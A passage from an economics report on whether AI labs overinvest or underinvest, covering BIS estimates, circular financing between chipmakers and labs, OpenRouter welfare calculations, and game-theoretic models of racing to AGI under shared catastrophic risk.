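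A lab's investment can also benefit users by more than they pay. If a better model saves a customer $500 a month and costs $100, the customer keeps $400, which the lab ignores when it decides how much to invest. Ignoring this gain pushes labs toward investing too little. Two studies from 2026 reach opposite conclusions about which effect is larger.

### The case that investment is too high

*The AI investment race*, a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, models firms competing for a few dominant positions. Each firm considers its own chance of winning one but ignores how its spending lowers the other firms' chances. In the simple contest described earlier, two equal labs competing for a prize of 1 spend a total of 0.5, and five would spend 0.8. If all the labs cut their spending by 90%, each would have the same chance of winning as before, so most of the spending only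 cancels out other labs' spending.

The efficient amount of AI investment is still well above zero, because data centres also produce something useful. The BIS paper sets its model's parameters using company accounts and disclosed deals, and finds that the industry invests about 1.5 times the efficient amount, or about three times where demand is less elastic. Five large companies plan to spend roughly $800 billion in 2026. Applied to that total, the ratios imply an efficient amount of about $530 billion, or about $270 billion where demand is less elastic. The ratios are model estimates, since nobody can observe the efficient amount directly.

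Demand is elastic if a small fall in price brings in a lot of new use. To see one way this can matter, suppose five equal firms share $100 billion in revenue, and one expands its capacity by 5 per cent, which adds 1 per cent to the industry's total capacity.

| | Elastic demand | Less elastic demand |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in price | 0.25% | 0.67% |
| Rise in the expanding firm's revenue | $0.95 billion | $0.86 billion |
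| Fall in rivals' revenue | $0.20 billion | $0.53 billion |

Rivals lose about a fifth of what the firm gains when demand is elastic, and about three fifths when it is less elastic. Here they lose revenue because prices fall, so their customers gain what the rivals lose. Whether the expansion is wasteful depends on how much of the customers' gain the calculation includes.

### Committing too early

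The BIS paper also finds that the rush to commit early makes a bust more likely, which is a separate problem from how much firms build. In an earlier example, a cluster cost 100 and had an equal chance of being worth 180 or 60, which firms would learn a year later. If five firms wait to find out, they build five clusters if the value is 180 and none if it is 60. If they all build now for fear of losing their place, they have an even chance of ending up with five clusters that are each worth 40 less than they cost.

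Five clusters may be exactly the right number when the news is good, so the firms' mistake is to build before they know. (Waiting has a cost too, which the example leaves out, because users would have to do without the clusters for a year.)

When companies build too much capacity, prices fall, so AI has to be more useful for the investment to pay off. According to the BIS paper, only a strong improvement in productivity can sustain the boom, and a larger boom leads to a deeper bust if that improvement doesn't come.

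### Debt and circular financing

Debt can turn a disappointing investment into a default. If a firm's cluster turns out to be worth 60, the firm can still repay its lenders if it borrowed 50 to build it, but not if it borrowed 80. In the second case, the lenders have to sell the chips, and the most likely buyers are other AI companies that are also short of money. If the forced sale brings in only 35, the lenders lose 45 instead of the 20 they would have lost had the chips sold for 60. Low sale prices also reduce the value of other firms' clusters as collateral, so even a firm that borrowed only 50 may be unable to renew its loan.

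A bust is not a complete waste if other firms can use the assets left behind. After the telecoms crash of 2001, newcomers could buy long-lived networks cheaply. Kshirsagar and Chen (2026), in *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap*, argue that AI chips have such short useful lives that a glut would not help newcomers in the same way. The buildings and power connections would last much longer, but chips are the largest expense.

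The damage a bust does outside the industry depends on who financed the boom. VoxEU's *Of AI bubbles and crashes* argues that bubbles in new technology can bring real benefits when shareholders provide the money, and that policymakers should worry mainly if AI comes to depend on bank credit or encourages risk-taking elsewhere. In January 2026, the BIS's *Financing the AI boom* judged the risks to the economy and the financial system moderate, but expected AI companies to rely less on their own cash and more on debt, including loans from private funds. Several of the largest have since spent more cash than they generated.

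In circular financing, a company funds its own customers, who use the money to buy its products. Takshashila Institution's *The AI Investment Cycle* (2026) gives the example of the chip company Nvidia, which committed in September 2025 to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, while OpenAI committed to buying millions of Nvidia's chips.

Suppose a chip company buys $10 billion of a lab's shares and the lab spends the money on chips that cost $4 billion to make. The chip company reports $10 billion in sales, but all the cash it received was its own. In effect, it has traded chips that cost it $4 billion for shares in the lab. If the lab fails, the shares become worthless and the orders stop at the same time. An investor who took the sales as evidence of independent demand would overestimate both the chip company and the market for AI.

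Such deals don't show that demand for AI is fake. Google's recent investment in Anthropic could reach $30 billion, but Anthropic has agreed to pay Google at least $121 billion for computing, so at least three quarters of that money has to come from Anthropic's customers or other investors. Outsiders can rarely do even this rough calculation. The BIS warned that companies often disclose little about these deals, and that several lenders may have a claim on the same asset (Quartz, 2026). If a company takes out two loans of 60 against the same chips, and the chips are worth 60, they can cover only half of the debt.

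The BIS paper finds that one firm's failure can spread to others through these links, especially when a few firms are involved in most of the deals. OpenAI and Anthropic account for about 89 per cent of the contract value in the investors' tally described earlier, so AI seems to be concentrated in this way. If one of them failed, a cloud company could lose its largest tenant and the value of its shares in that tenant, just as its own loans for the tenant's data centres came due.

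### The case that investment is too low

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, the study of model sales on OpenRouter, reaches the opposite conclusion about investment in models. It examines what happens if one lab slightly improves its model while its rivals' plans stay the same. The social benefit is the change in all labs' profits plus the gain to the software developers who buy the models.

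As an example based on the paper's estimates, suppose three labs each have 27 per cent of customers and sales of $27 billion a year, and the other 19 per cent of customers use open models, which sell at cost. The labs' gross margin is 73 per cent, the paper's median. One lab improves its model by 0.01 capability units, or about three and a half days of progress at the frontier.

| Yearly effect of the improvement | $ million |
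|---|---|
| Profit from customers who switch to the lab | +396 |
| Profit because its customers use the better model more | +198 |
| Rivals' lost profit | −293 |
| Users' uncaptured gain | +396 |
| Total for society | +697 |

Society gains $697 million, 17 per cent more than the lab's $594 million, so the lab stops investing too soon. Users gain so much because labs rarely change a model's price after release, so a customer who would have chosen this lab anyway gets a better product for the same money.

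Business stealing is 74 per cent of users' uncaptured gain in this example. The paper's general formula for the ratio is

λ·m·(1 − s₀ − s),

where m is the gross margin, s₀ is the share of customers who use open models and other alternatives, and s is the lab's own share. The number λ measures how sensitive customers are to price. If it is 2, a small seller that raises its price by 1 per cent loses about 2 per cent of its customers. The margin that maximises a lab's profit, if it takes its rivals' prices as given, is 1/(λ(1 − s)). Substituting this for m gives

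(1 − s₀ − s)/(1 − s) = 0.54/0.73 = 0.74.

The same share of the lab's new customers, 74 per cent, come from its rivals. The other 26 per cent come from open models, and nobody loses profit when they switch.

With this pricing rule, business stealing is smaller than users' gain whenever open models have any customers. The direction of the result therefore follows from the paper's demand model, and the data determine only its size. The ratio of business stealing to users' gain was 0.64 up to May 2025 and rose to 0.79 afterwards as open models lost share. If open models lost all their customers, the ratio would reach 1 and the two effects would cancel out.

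The paper also calculates the ratio without assuming that labs choose the most profitable margin. With margins from 40 to 80 per cent and several estimates of λ, the ratio ranges from 0.15 to 0.89. At a margin of 80 per cent, business stealing would be the larger effect only if λ were above 2.3, and the estimates run from 0.69 to about 2. These results are reassuring but not decisive, because the paper has no experiment in which prices changed at random and its margin figures come from open models. Labs with closed models don't reveal the cost of running them.

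### Would competing labs release models too often?

This calculation assumes that rivals don't react, so the paper also models two identical labs competing to release new versions. The best model that anyone could release improves steadily. Each month, each lab decides whether to pay a fixed cost to release a model of that quality or to keep selling its existing version, which falls further behind.

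The table compares the labs with a cartel that maximises their joint profit and a planner who also counts users' gain. The last column uses a higher estimate of λ, which reduces users' gain in money terms.

| Cost of a release, as a share of the market's annual revenue | Cartel: releases per lab per year | Competing labs | Planner | Planner, smaller users' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 4 | 6 | 12 | 12 |
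| 0.6% | 3 | 4 | 12 | 6 |
| 4% | 1.3 | 1.5 | 4 | 3 |
| 6% | 1.1 | 1.2 | 4 | 2.4 |

The competing labs always release more often than the cartel, because each gains by taking the other's customers. They always release less often than the planner, because neither receives the full benefit to users. So in this model the labs' reactions don't reverse the earlier result.

The two labs take turns in the lead and never release in the same month. If a release costs 0.6 per cent, each lab releases about two months after the other, and if it costs 4 per cent, about six months after. Between 1 and 3 per cent, the model has no equilibrium in which each lab follows a fixed rule, because each lab's best rule keeps changing in response to the other's. Real labs react faster than those in the model, as Anthropic's typical lag of one week shows.

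The model is of little use for judging how much computing power the labs should buy. In the model, the frontier advances at the same speed whatever the labs do, and they decide only when to bring the frontier's improvements to market. A planner who wanted more frequent releases might not want more data centres.

### Why the studies disagree

The two studies partly cover different assets. The BIS paper is mostly about capital such as data centres and chips, while *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* is about the quality of models. A lab can sell a better model to any number of customers without developing it again, but each extra chip can answer only so many requests. The industry could therefore have too many chips and still do too little to improve its models. But labs train models on the same chips, so a glut of chips would make research cheaper and reduce the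 underinvestment in models.

The studies also describe different rewards. In the BIS paper, firms compete for a few dominant positions, so a firm that falls slightly behind can lose almost everything. On OpenRouter, a lab that falls three and a half months behind keeps about half its share, and its rival's lead soon fades. The more the reward depends on beating rivals rather than attracting new customers, the stronger the case that firms invest too much.

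AI's value to the whole economy is even less certain. Wachter and Wachter estimate a 2.7-fold rise in productivity, but they derived this figure from the industry's spending, so it can't justify that spending. They contrast it with the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate of about 0.7 percentage points over ten years. The BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026) notes that studies of individual tasks often find time savings of 20 to 50 per cent, while estimates for the whole economy are much lower because firms find it hard to adopt AI widely.

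The remaining difference is how much users gain. Suppose labs invest until the last dollar earns them one dollar of profit, with 50 cents of it taken from rivals, close to the figure in the three-lab example. The last dollar invested is then worth 50 cents to society plus whatever users gain. Suppose also that the race leads the industry to invest 100 units, and that quadrupling the industry's investment would halve the return on the last dollar.

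| Users' gain from the last dollar | Society's return on it | Efficient investment | Actual investment relative to efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.08 | $0.58 | 34 | 3.0 times |
| $0.32 | $0.82 | 67 | 1.5 times |
| $0.50 | $1.00 | 100 | Equal |
| $0.67 | $1.17 | 137 | 0.7 times |

The top two rows reproduce the ratios in the BIS paper, and the bottom row uses the users' gain from the three-lab example. The race is the same in every row, but the conclusion about whether the industry invests too much reverses once users gain more than 50 cents. A different assumption about diminishing returns would change the efficient amounts but not that threshold.

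Neither study measures users' gain directly. Company accounts show what firms spend and owe, but not what customers would have been willing to pay, so the BIS paper's results depend on an assumption about demand. One change to that assumption doubles the ratio. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* infers the gain from which models software developers choose. Some of that gain may be business stealing. If two software companies each buy a better model to win the same client, both would pay for it, but only one wins the client. But the calculation also leaves out whatever the software companies' own customers gain.

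It also leaves out debt, defaults and forced sales, which can make an investment worse for society than the labs' profits suggest. Harm from dangerous systems is a separate question, but it could outweigh all of these effects.

### What evidence would decide between them?

Price experiments would help most. If a lab charged randomly chosen customers slightly more, it would learn how many left, and so how much the others value its model above the price. In the paper's formula, at a gross margin of 60 per cent, business stealing outweighs users' gain only if λ exceeds about 3.1. Labs could easily run this test but have little reason to publish the results.

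Outsiders could also watch sales when a lab opens a large new cluster. If rivals' sales fall by nearly as much as the lab's rise, while prices and service stay about the same, most of the new revenue is business stealing. If rivals' sales hold up, the cluster is serving new demand. New capacity probably took little business from anyone during the shortage of 2026, so the test will be more informative for capacity due in 2027 and later, if supply catches up with demand.

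A downturn would show whether the BIS paper is right about fragility. Prices for used chips and the number of lenders who aren't repaid would indicate how much of the loss spreads beyond the firms that invested. But neither a bust nor a boom would show whether the investment was wise when firms made it.

### Does the first mover overinvest?

Neither study shows whether a particular first mover invests too much relative to its follower. The BIS ratio covers the whole industry. If the efficient total is 100 and two labs build 150, the ratio is the same whether the first mover built 100 and the follower 50, or the reverse. The welfare calculation in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* assumes identical labs, and in the paper's release model they take turns leading.

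Huisman and Kort's model of capacity, described earlier, does distinguish between the two firms. Earlier comparisons in that model left out customers' gains, which a planner would include. With the lower volatility, a planner who could build two plants would build them at the same levels of demand, X, as the cartel but make each twice as large.

| | First plant: demand when built | First plant: size | Second plant: demand when built | Second plant: size | Total |
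|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartel | 0.20 | 0.200 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.400 |
| Racing firms | 0.17 | 0.232 | 0.31 | 0.256 | 0.488 |
| Planner | 0.20 | 0.400 | 0.40 | 0.400 | 0.800 |

The racing firms build more than the cartel but much less than the planner. Their total would be efficient only if about 36 per cent of customers' measured gain were a real gain to society. Both firms also invest sooner than the planner would, so in this model the race makes them build too early and too small. The first mover's plant is 58 per cent of the size of the planner's first plant, and the follower's is 64 per cent of the size of the planner's second.

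## Does a danger shared by everyone slow the race?

The costs and benefits weighed so far leave out the chance that an AI system causes a catastrophe. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that this danger won't slow the race if the catastrophe would hurt all the competitors equally. In most models of investment, by contrast, a larger possible loss gives a firm more reason to wait. The paper, which revises a 2025 version called *The Suicide Region*, is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Tan writes about two countries, but the same reasoning applies to two labs.

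### Why the danger cancels out

In Tan's game, the first firm to deploy AGI takes the whole prize and the game ends. Let π be the chance that the system is safe, V the prize if it is, I the leader's cost of deploying it, and D the loss that each firm suffers if it is unsafe. Leading is then worth

πV − (1 − π)D − I,

and following is worth

−(1 − π)D.

The follower also risks losing D in a catastrophe, even if it stays out of the race. Subtracting the value of staying out from the value of entering therefore leaves πV − I, so the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect which choice is better.

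If π is 0.9, V is 100, D is 1,000 and I is 50, leading is worth 90 − 100 − 50 = −60 and following is worth −100. A firm that expects its rival to deploy will therefore deploy first, although each firm would get 0 if neither deployed. If D doubles, leading is worth −160 and following −200, so leading is still better by 40.

Tan calls the range of prizes for which firms race into a loss the "suicide region". In the example, it runs from about 56 to 167. Below 56, the prize doesn't justify the cost of deploying, and above 167, leading is profitable despite the danger. Doubling D raises the upper end to about 278 and leaves the lower end unchanged, so a greater danger widens the range. A Lowy Institute article places the United States and China inside this region today, but nobody can measure V, D or π well enough to check.

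A loss that falls only on the firm that deploys doesn't cancel out when a firm compares leading with following. Suppose the leader alone had to pay a penalty if its system proved unsafe. With a 10 per cent chance of having to pay, any penalty above 400 would make following the better choice. Tan calculates that a penalty of 2D would make the leader as cautious as a planner who counted both firms' losses, but accepts that no firm could put up that much money.

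The chance of safety, π, doesn't cancel out either. Going first is better only if π is above I/V, which is 0.5 here. A "warning shot" (a limited AI disaster) could persuade firms that their own systems are less safe than they had thought, and if their estimates of π fell below 0.5, neither would want to deploy first. This weakens Tan's conclusion that a warning shot would not slow the race because it would only raise firms' estimates of D.

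Tan's result also holds only if the winner takes nearly everything. If the follower received a share S of the prize, the gain from leading would be (1 − 2S)πV − I, which is negative in the example once S exceeds about 22 per cent. Today's AI market doesn't fit this assumption well, since a lab that falls a few months behind keeps many of its customers. Tan expects AGI to be different because whoever has it first could dominate everyone else.

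Early investment makes the problem worse. Suppose a lab has already spent 45 of the 50 on data centres and training. It can't get that money back, so only the remaining 5 counts when it decides whether to deploy. Going first is now better by 85 instead of 40, and it stays better as long as the chance of safety is above 5 per cent. A lab that invested early may therefore be harder to stop later.

### When each firm thinks itself safer

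So far, both firms' systems have been equally safe. Suppose instead that a firm gives its own system a 90 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 80 per cent. Leading is still worth −60, but following is now worth −200, because the rival's system is twice as likely to cause a catastrophe. The gain from leading becomes

π₁V − I + D(π₁ − π₂),

where π₁ is the firm's own chance of safety and π₂ is its rival's. With D at 1,000, the gain is 140, and with D at 2,000 it is 240. A larger catastrophe now strengthens the motive to go first. Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium". In the example, it is so large that the firm would deploy first even if the prize were worth nothing.

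Both firms can reason this way, though at most one of them is right. Tan argues that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all used this reasoning to justify competing. Elon Musk, for instance, presented xAI as a correction to rivals whose systems he considered misaligned.

The same term can also discourage a firm from leading. A firm that rates its own system 80 per cent safe and its rival's 90 per cent safe gets −170 from leading and −100 from following, so it would rather follow. If the firms agreed about which of them was safer, the less safe one might let the other lead, and a larger D would give it more reason to. Safety tests that both firms trusted could therefore slow the race even if they made neither system safer.

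### If the rival might wait

Following is worth −100 only if the rival really does deploy. Suppose that a firm which holds back expects its rival to deploy with probability p, and that each firm gets 0 if neither deploys. Holding back is then worth −100p, and going first is better only if p is above 60 per cent. In general, p must exceed

1 − (πV − I)/[(1 − π)D].

D is back in the calculation, and a larger D makes firms more cautious.

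| Shared loss D | Value of leading | Value of following | Probability of the rival deploying above which leading is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0 | −40 | 0% |
| 1,000 | −60 | −100 | 60% |
| 2,000 | −160 | −200 | 80% |
| 10,000 | −960 | −1,000 | 96% |

The cancellation is therefore exact only when the firm is certain its rival will go ahead. With D at 10,000, even a 5 per cent chance that the rival will hold back makes waiting better.

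The blog post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that the common description of the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma is correct only when the danger is small. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Above a certain level of danger, the race becomes a stag hunt, in which each side wants to do whatever the other does. In the example, a firm that is sure its rival will wait prefers to wait too, because waiting gives it 0 and racing gives it −60. Both firms racing and both firms waiting are then equilibria, and both firms prefer the one in which they wait.

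The post's model leaves out the cost of deploying. In it, a side that expects its rival to wait will race only if the chance of catastrophe is below W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the harm from a catastrophe. That threshold is 50 per cent if a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, and 10 per cent if it is nine times as bad. According to the post, Musk and Anthropic's Dario Amodei have both put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent or more. If they also think a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning is good, which they may not, their estimates would make it possible for both sides to wait.

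Hunter Ash, whose argument the post tries to answer, objects that a rival could build AGI in secret, and that it would then be too late to respond. This is a serious problem for any plan to wait together. In the example, a firm that sees a 70 per cent chance of a secret deployment should go first, even though both firms would prefer to wait. The post accepts that verification and assurance are the hard part.

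Tan answers that the race has already begun, so each side should expect the other to continue. Tan contrasts this with a 2025 RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players choose before any race begins and can both hold back if the harm from misaligned AI would outweigh the advantage of being first. But a rival's plans can also change during a race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race. Suppose a rival has a 50 per cent chance of deploying if left alone, but a 70 per cent chance if it sees a firm hurrying. A firm that hurried only as a precaution would then give itself a good reason to go first.

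### If haste adds to the danger

Tan's comparison also assumes that the system is equally safe whoever deploys it. But a race can make the system less likely to be safe by leaving less time for alignment, the work of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that a race will take money as well as time away from this work.

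Tan's model does allow for time by setting π equal to 1 − e^(−λτ), where τ is the time spent on safety research and λ is how quickly that research raises π. But Tan compares leading and following at the same date, so both have the same π. If holding back means the rival deploys later, following becomes safer. Suppose the firm could deploy now with a 90 per cent chance of safety, while its rival would deploy later with a 95 per cent chance. Following is then worth −50, compared with −60 for leading.

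Holding back becomes the better choice when the delay raises π, the chance of safety, by more than (πV − I)/D, using the value of π today. In the example, this threshold is 4 percentage points, and a larger D lowers it. If a 90 per cent chance of safety takes five years of research, Tan's formula implies that 94 per cent takes about 13 months more. In that case, a firm should hold back if its rival is more than about 13 months from deploying.

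The firm won't get 13 months if its rival is ready to deploy. Suppose both firms could deploy at any time and plan to wait seven years, until π reaches 0.96. Leading would then be worth 6 and following −40. Each firm would rather deploy a day earlier than let the other lead, and a day of research makes almost no difference to safety. The planned date therefore keeps moving earlier until leading and following are worth the same, as in the earlier preemption race. With these numbers, the firms end up deploying after a year and a half, when π is 0.5 and each expects to lose 500.

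This is an extreme case, because each firm is certain that the other would deploy a moment later. But it shows that the danger of haste does not slow a race by itself. A firm also has to believe that its own restraint will substantially delay the first deployment.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* treats speed as a matter of degree. Three labs each decide how much of their computing to use for making AI more capable. Safety knowledge grows with time, so a slower lab knows more about safety when it reaches the dangerous stages. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all three, but each lab ignores the two thirds of the loss that would fall on the others when it chooses its speed.

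The danger slows the labs here, but the prize for arriving early offsets most of the slowdown. The table covers the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

| | Length of the period, in months | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 18 | 75% |
| The same, if the prize depended half as strongly on arriving early | 29 | 49% |
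| The same, if the prize didn't depend on speed at all | 55 | 12% |
| One common speed that maximises the labs' joint payoff | 69 | 6% |

These figures illustrate the model and are not forecasts. The paper takes the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, then sets the importance of arriving early to a value at which the labs choose that pace in equilibrium. If the scenario's chance of catastrophe were below about 12 per cent, no such value would exist.

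The result depends on how much a month of delay improves safety. A racing lab slows down only if another month would cut the cumulative hazard by about 0.083, while the threshold for labs under a common rule is 0.0025. For small values, the cumulative hazard is roughly the probability of catastrophe. If safety knowledge didn't improve with time, delay would only prolong exposure to dangerous systems, and labs wouldn't slow down with or without a common rule.

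### Dividing effort between speed and safety

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models firms that decide how tightly to restrict their AI. Looser restrictions give a firm a stronger product, but the chance of a catastrophe depends only on the least careful firm. A firm that is stricter than its rival therefore lowers its chance of winning without making anyone safer, so it loosens its restrictions until they match its rival's.

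Having no restrictions at all is always an equilibrium, because no firm can reduce the danger alone. Safer equilibria can exist too, since a firm that becomes less careful than all the others adds to the danger it faces itself. For a level of restriction to hold, loosening it by 1 per cent must reduce everyone's chance of avoiding catastrophe by at least

α · (N − 1)/N² · v/(1 + v/N) per cent,

where N is the number of firms, v is the prize relative to the loss from a catastrophe, and α measures how strongly a better product decides who wins. The value of v that matters is the one for the firm keenest to win. With α at 1 and v at 0.1, the required reduction is 0.024 per cent for two firms and 0.016 per cent for five.

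In Polborn's model, a larger catastrophe lowers v and makes caution easier to sustain. This is the opposite of Tan's result, because a firm in Polborn's model can add to the danger by its own choice. But if α is high enough, firms drop all restrictions even when the prize is tiny compared with the loss. Polborn also notes that firms can settle on the best equilibrium if they choose one after another, because the first mover can choose caution and expect the others to match it.

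The only drawback of restrictions in that model is a weaker product. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* instead gives each firm limited resources to divide between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and spending on safety makes a catastrophe less likely if it gets there first.

More resources always make AGI arrive sooner in this model, but they can raise or lower the chance of catastrophe. Suppose a firm has 100 units and spends 60 on speed and 40 on safety. If it receives 20 more and splits them equally, AGI arrives sooner and is safer. If it instead divides all 120 into 85 for speed and 35 for safety, AGI arrives sooner but is more dangerous.

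The effect of extra resources on safety depends on whether the number of firms is above a critical value. Below it, a firm's expected payoff from reaching AGI is positive, and extra resources can make the outcome safer. Above it, the expected payoff is negative, but firms race anyway, and extra resources increase the danger. A plausible reason is that a firm that expects to profit has more to protect, while a firm that races only because others do mainly wants to avoid being beaten.

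In an account by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explains why firms race at a loss much as Tan does. A catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. But the model described there leaves more room for restraint than Tan's, because if one firm can convincingly commit to more safety and less speed, its competitors slow down too. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* only partly supports this result. In its model, rivals slow down in response to a small act of restraint if the prize is large relative to the rest of what the labs stand to lose, but speed up if it is small.

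The models also differ on whether more competitors make the race more dangerous. In Polborn's 2025 model, the race is most dangerous with two firms when the prize is small compared with the loss, because with more firms, loosening safety slightly is less likely to decide the winner. In the 2026 model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed and makes a catastrophe more likely. A large lab with spare resources could therefore be safer than several small ones, but only if it uses them for safety.

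### Waiting to learn from a rival's trial

A firm may also hold back to let its rival take the risk. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model two firms that can each deploy now or in a second period. A safe system earns 1 per period if it is the only one on the market. An unsafe one costs its owner a liability L, and the owner then withdraws it. If both firms deploy at the same time, they split the market, which halves each firm's profit or liability.

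A firm can test its system privately while it waits. If both systems prove safe, a firm that deployed alone in the first period keeps more than half of the market in the second. The firms' risks may also be correlated, because labs build their models in similar ways.

Suppose tests are perfect, each system has a 20 per cent chance of being unsafe, and L is 5. A firm that deploys early expects to lose 0.2 in the first period, since 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2. Suppose also that the early firm would keep 80 per cent of the market instead of 50 per cent. With a correlation of 0.5, both systems are safe with a probability of 72 per cent, so this advantage is worth 0.72 × 0.3 = 0.216 if both periods count equally. That is more than the expected loss of 0.2, so both firms deploy early. Each then expects 0.34, but would expect 0.44 if both waited.

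A larger loss does slow these firms:

| Liability L for an unsafe system | What the firms do |
|---|---|
| Below 4 | Both deploy early, which is also best for their joint profit |
| 4 to about 5.1 | Both deploy early, although both would gain by waiting |
| About 5.1 to 6.2 | Either both deploy early or both wait |
| Above about 6.2 | Both wait |

A race is certain when the advantage of going first exceeds the expected first-period loss, and impossible when the advantage is less than half of that loss. Between those two thresholds, each firm deploys early only if it expects the other to, because the two would share the loss. More similar technology makes a race more likely, since both systems are then more often safe at the same time and the early firm's larger share matters more.

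Danger slows the race here because the loss L falls only on the firm that deploys, so a firm can avoid it by waiting. If an unsafe system harmed the follower as much as the leader, waiting would not protect the follower.

The firms can also be too slow when tests are imperfect. Suppose the two systems are either both safe or both unsafe, L is 7, tests catch 70 per cent of unsafe systems, and the early firm keeps only 60 per cent of the market. The other numbers stay the same.

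| | First firm's expected profit | Second firm's expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both deploy early | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Only the first deploys early | −0.12 | 0.32 |
| Both wait | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Each firm prefers to wait whatever the other does, because it could learn from a rival's trial whether its own system was safe, without running one itself. Both therefore wait, although both would earn more if both deployed early. Choi and colleagues find that, for a given first-mover advantage, firms race at first as the danger rises, then deploy early too little, and finally reach a range where they would wait even if they could coordinate.

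"Too little" refers only to the firms' joint profit. Choi and colleagues find that it is best for nobody to deploy early when an unsafe system would do great harm to society, unless later payoffs count for much more than early ones. Making firms pay for all the harm would not give them exactly the right incentives, because they don't receive all the benefit. If customers gain as much from a safe system as its owner earns, a single firm that is liable for half the harm chooses the socially best deployment date.

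Learning from a rival's trial also requires that everyone survives a failure and that the owner can withdraw the system. Those conditions hold for faulty products and many serious accidents, but not for the catastrophe in Tan's model. There, a failed trial ends the game for both firms, so the follower can't learn anything useful by letting its rival go first.

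## Can rivals make it worthwhile to wait?

In Tan's model, the shared danger doesn't affect a firm's decision to wait because its rival deploys anyway, but a firm has more reason to wait if its restraint makes its rival hold back too. Some lab leaders say they would hold back if their rivals did. At Davos in January 2026, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that all his competitors would join it, and he answered, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and ask why firms that would all rather stop might keep going.

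### Stopping for good

In the model, two firms improve their technology at the same steady speed until each decides to stop. Stopping is permanent, on the assumption that a firm can't easily rebuild the teams and infrastructure it has given up. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. As long as either firm continues, a disaster could end both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, the danger disappears and they keep earning money from what they have already built.

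Suppose first that each firm sees at once when the other stops. If its rival's technology stayed fixed, a firm that was level with its rival should stop when

D log π(t, t) ≤ λ(t).

The left side is the percentage rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own progress when both firms have reached technology t. The right side is the hazard, the yearly rate of disaster while development continues. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the race ends no later than the first date at which this condition holds. At that date either firm can end the race by stopping, because its rival will see it stop and won't want to continue alone.

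The latest date at which the firms stop depends on how strongly customers reward a lead. Suppose the value of a firm's market grows by 30 per cent a year as its technology improves, while the hazard starts at 20 per cent a year and grows by 40 per cent a year (all continuous rates). If the firms always split the customers evenly, they stop after about one year at the latest. If a one-year lead multiplies the ratio of a firm's market share to its rival's by 2.7, the limit is 3.5 years. If it multiplies the ratio by 20, which is roughly the effect a year of frontier progress had in programming on OpenRouter, the limit is 5.5 years. A smaller reward for being ahead would therefore shorten the race even without an agreement between the firms.

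### When news of a stop travels slowly

A firm that stops before its rival knows about it falls behind, and the danger continues in the meantime. Fudenberg and Koh assume that news of a stop arrives after a random delay that averages 1/ω years. To isolate the effect, they use a case in which the hazard is constant and so high that both firms would like to stop together immediately. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it, and r the discount rate. Every equilibrium then ends with the firms stopping if

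ω > rα/(λ − α + β),

and racing forever is an equilibrium if ω is below that value. News has to travel faster if progress is more profitable or the firms are less patient. It can travel more slowly if the hazard is higher or a rival's progress does more damage.

For example, if α = 0.3, β = 0.2, r = 0.2 and λ = 0.4, the threshold is 0.2, so racing forever is an equilibrium only if news takes more than five years to arrive on average. Racing forever is worth 2 years of current profit to each firm, and stopping together is worth 5. A firm that stops first gets 3.3 years of current profit if news takes a year to arrive and 4.4 if it takes three months.

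Five years is a long time for a lab to hide that it has stopped training, so slow news by itself is not much of an obstacle in this example. But each firm would rather stop second. With a one-year delay, a firm whose rival has already stopped gets 4.6 by racing until it hears the news, while a firm that stops first gets 3.3. Both firms therefore hold out for a while, in a war of attrition. If news is fast, they don't hold out for long, because stopping second gains them little and each extra month of racing lowers both firms' payoffs.

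### If the rival might never stop

Doubts about the rival do more damage. Fudenberg and Koh let each firm suspect that the other is irrational and will never stop. (A lab that was certain its own systems were safe would behave in the same way, so the rival need not be irrational.) Call the probability p that the rival is willing to stop "trust", and suppose again that news takes a year. A firm that stops first gets 3.33 if its rival is willing to stop but only 1.25 if it isn't, because the rival then keeps taking its customers and the danger never ends. Stopping first beats racing forever if

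3.33p + 1.25(1 − p) ≥ 2,

which requires trust of at least 36 per cent.

The firms could also plan to stop on the same date. A firm that keeps to the plan gets 5 if its rival does too. But it could instead race on and stop only when it hears that the rival has stopped, which is worth 4.62 if the rival is willing and 2 if it isn't. Keeping to the plan is better if

5p + 1.25(1 − p) ≥ 4.62p + 2(1 − p),

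which requires trust of at least 66 per cent.

| Average time for news of a stop to arrive | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 49% | 68% |
| 2 years | 55% | 52% |
| 1 year | 66% | 36% |
| 3 months | 87% | 24% |

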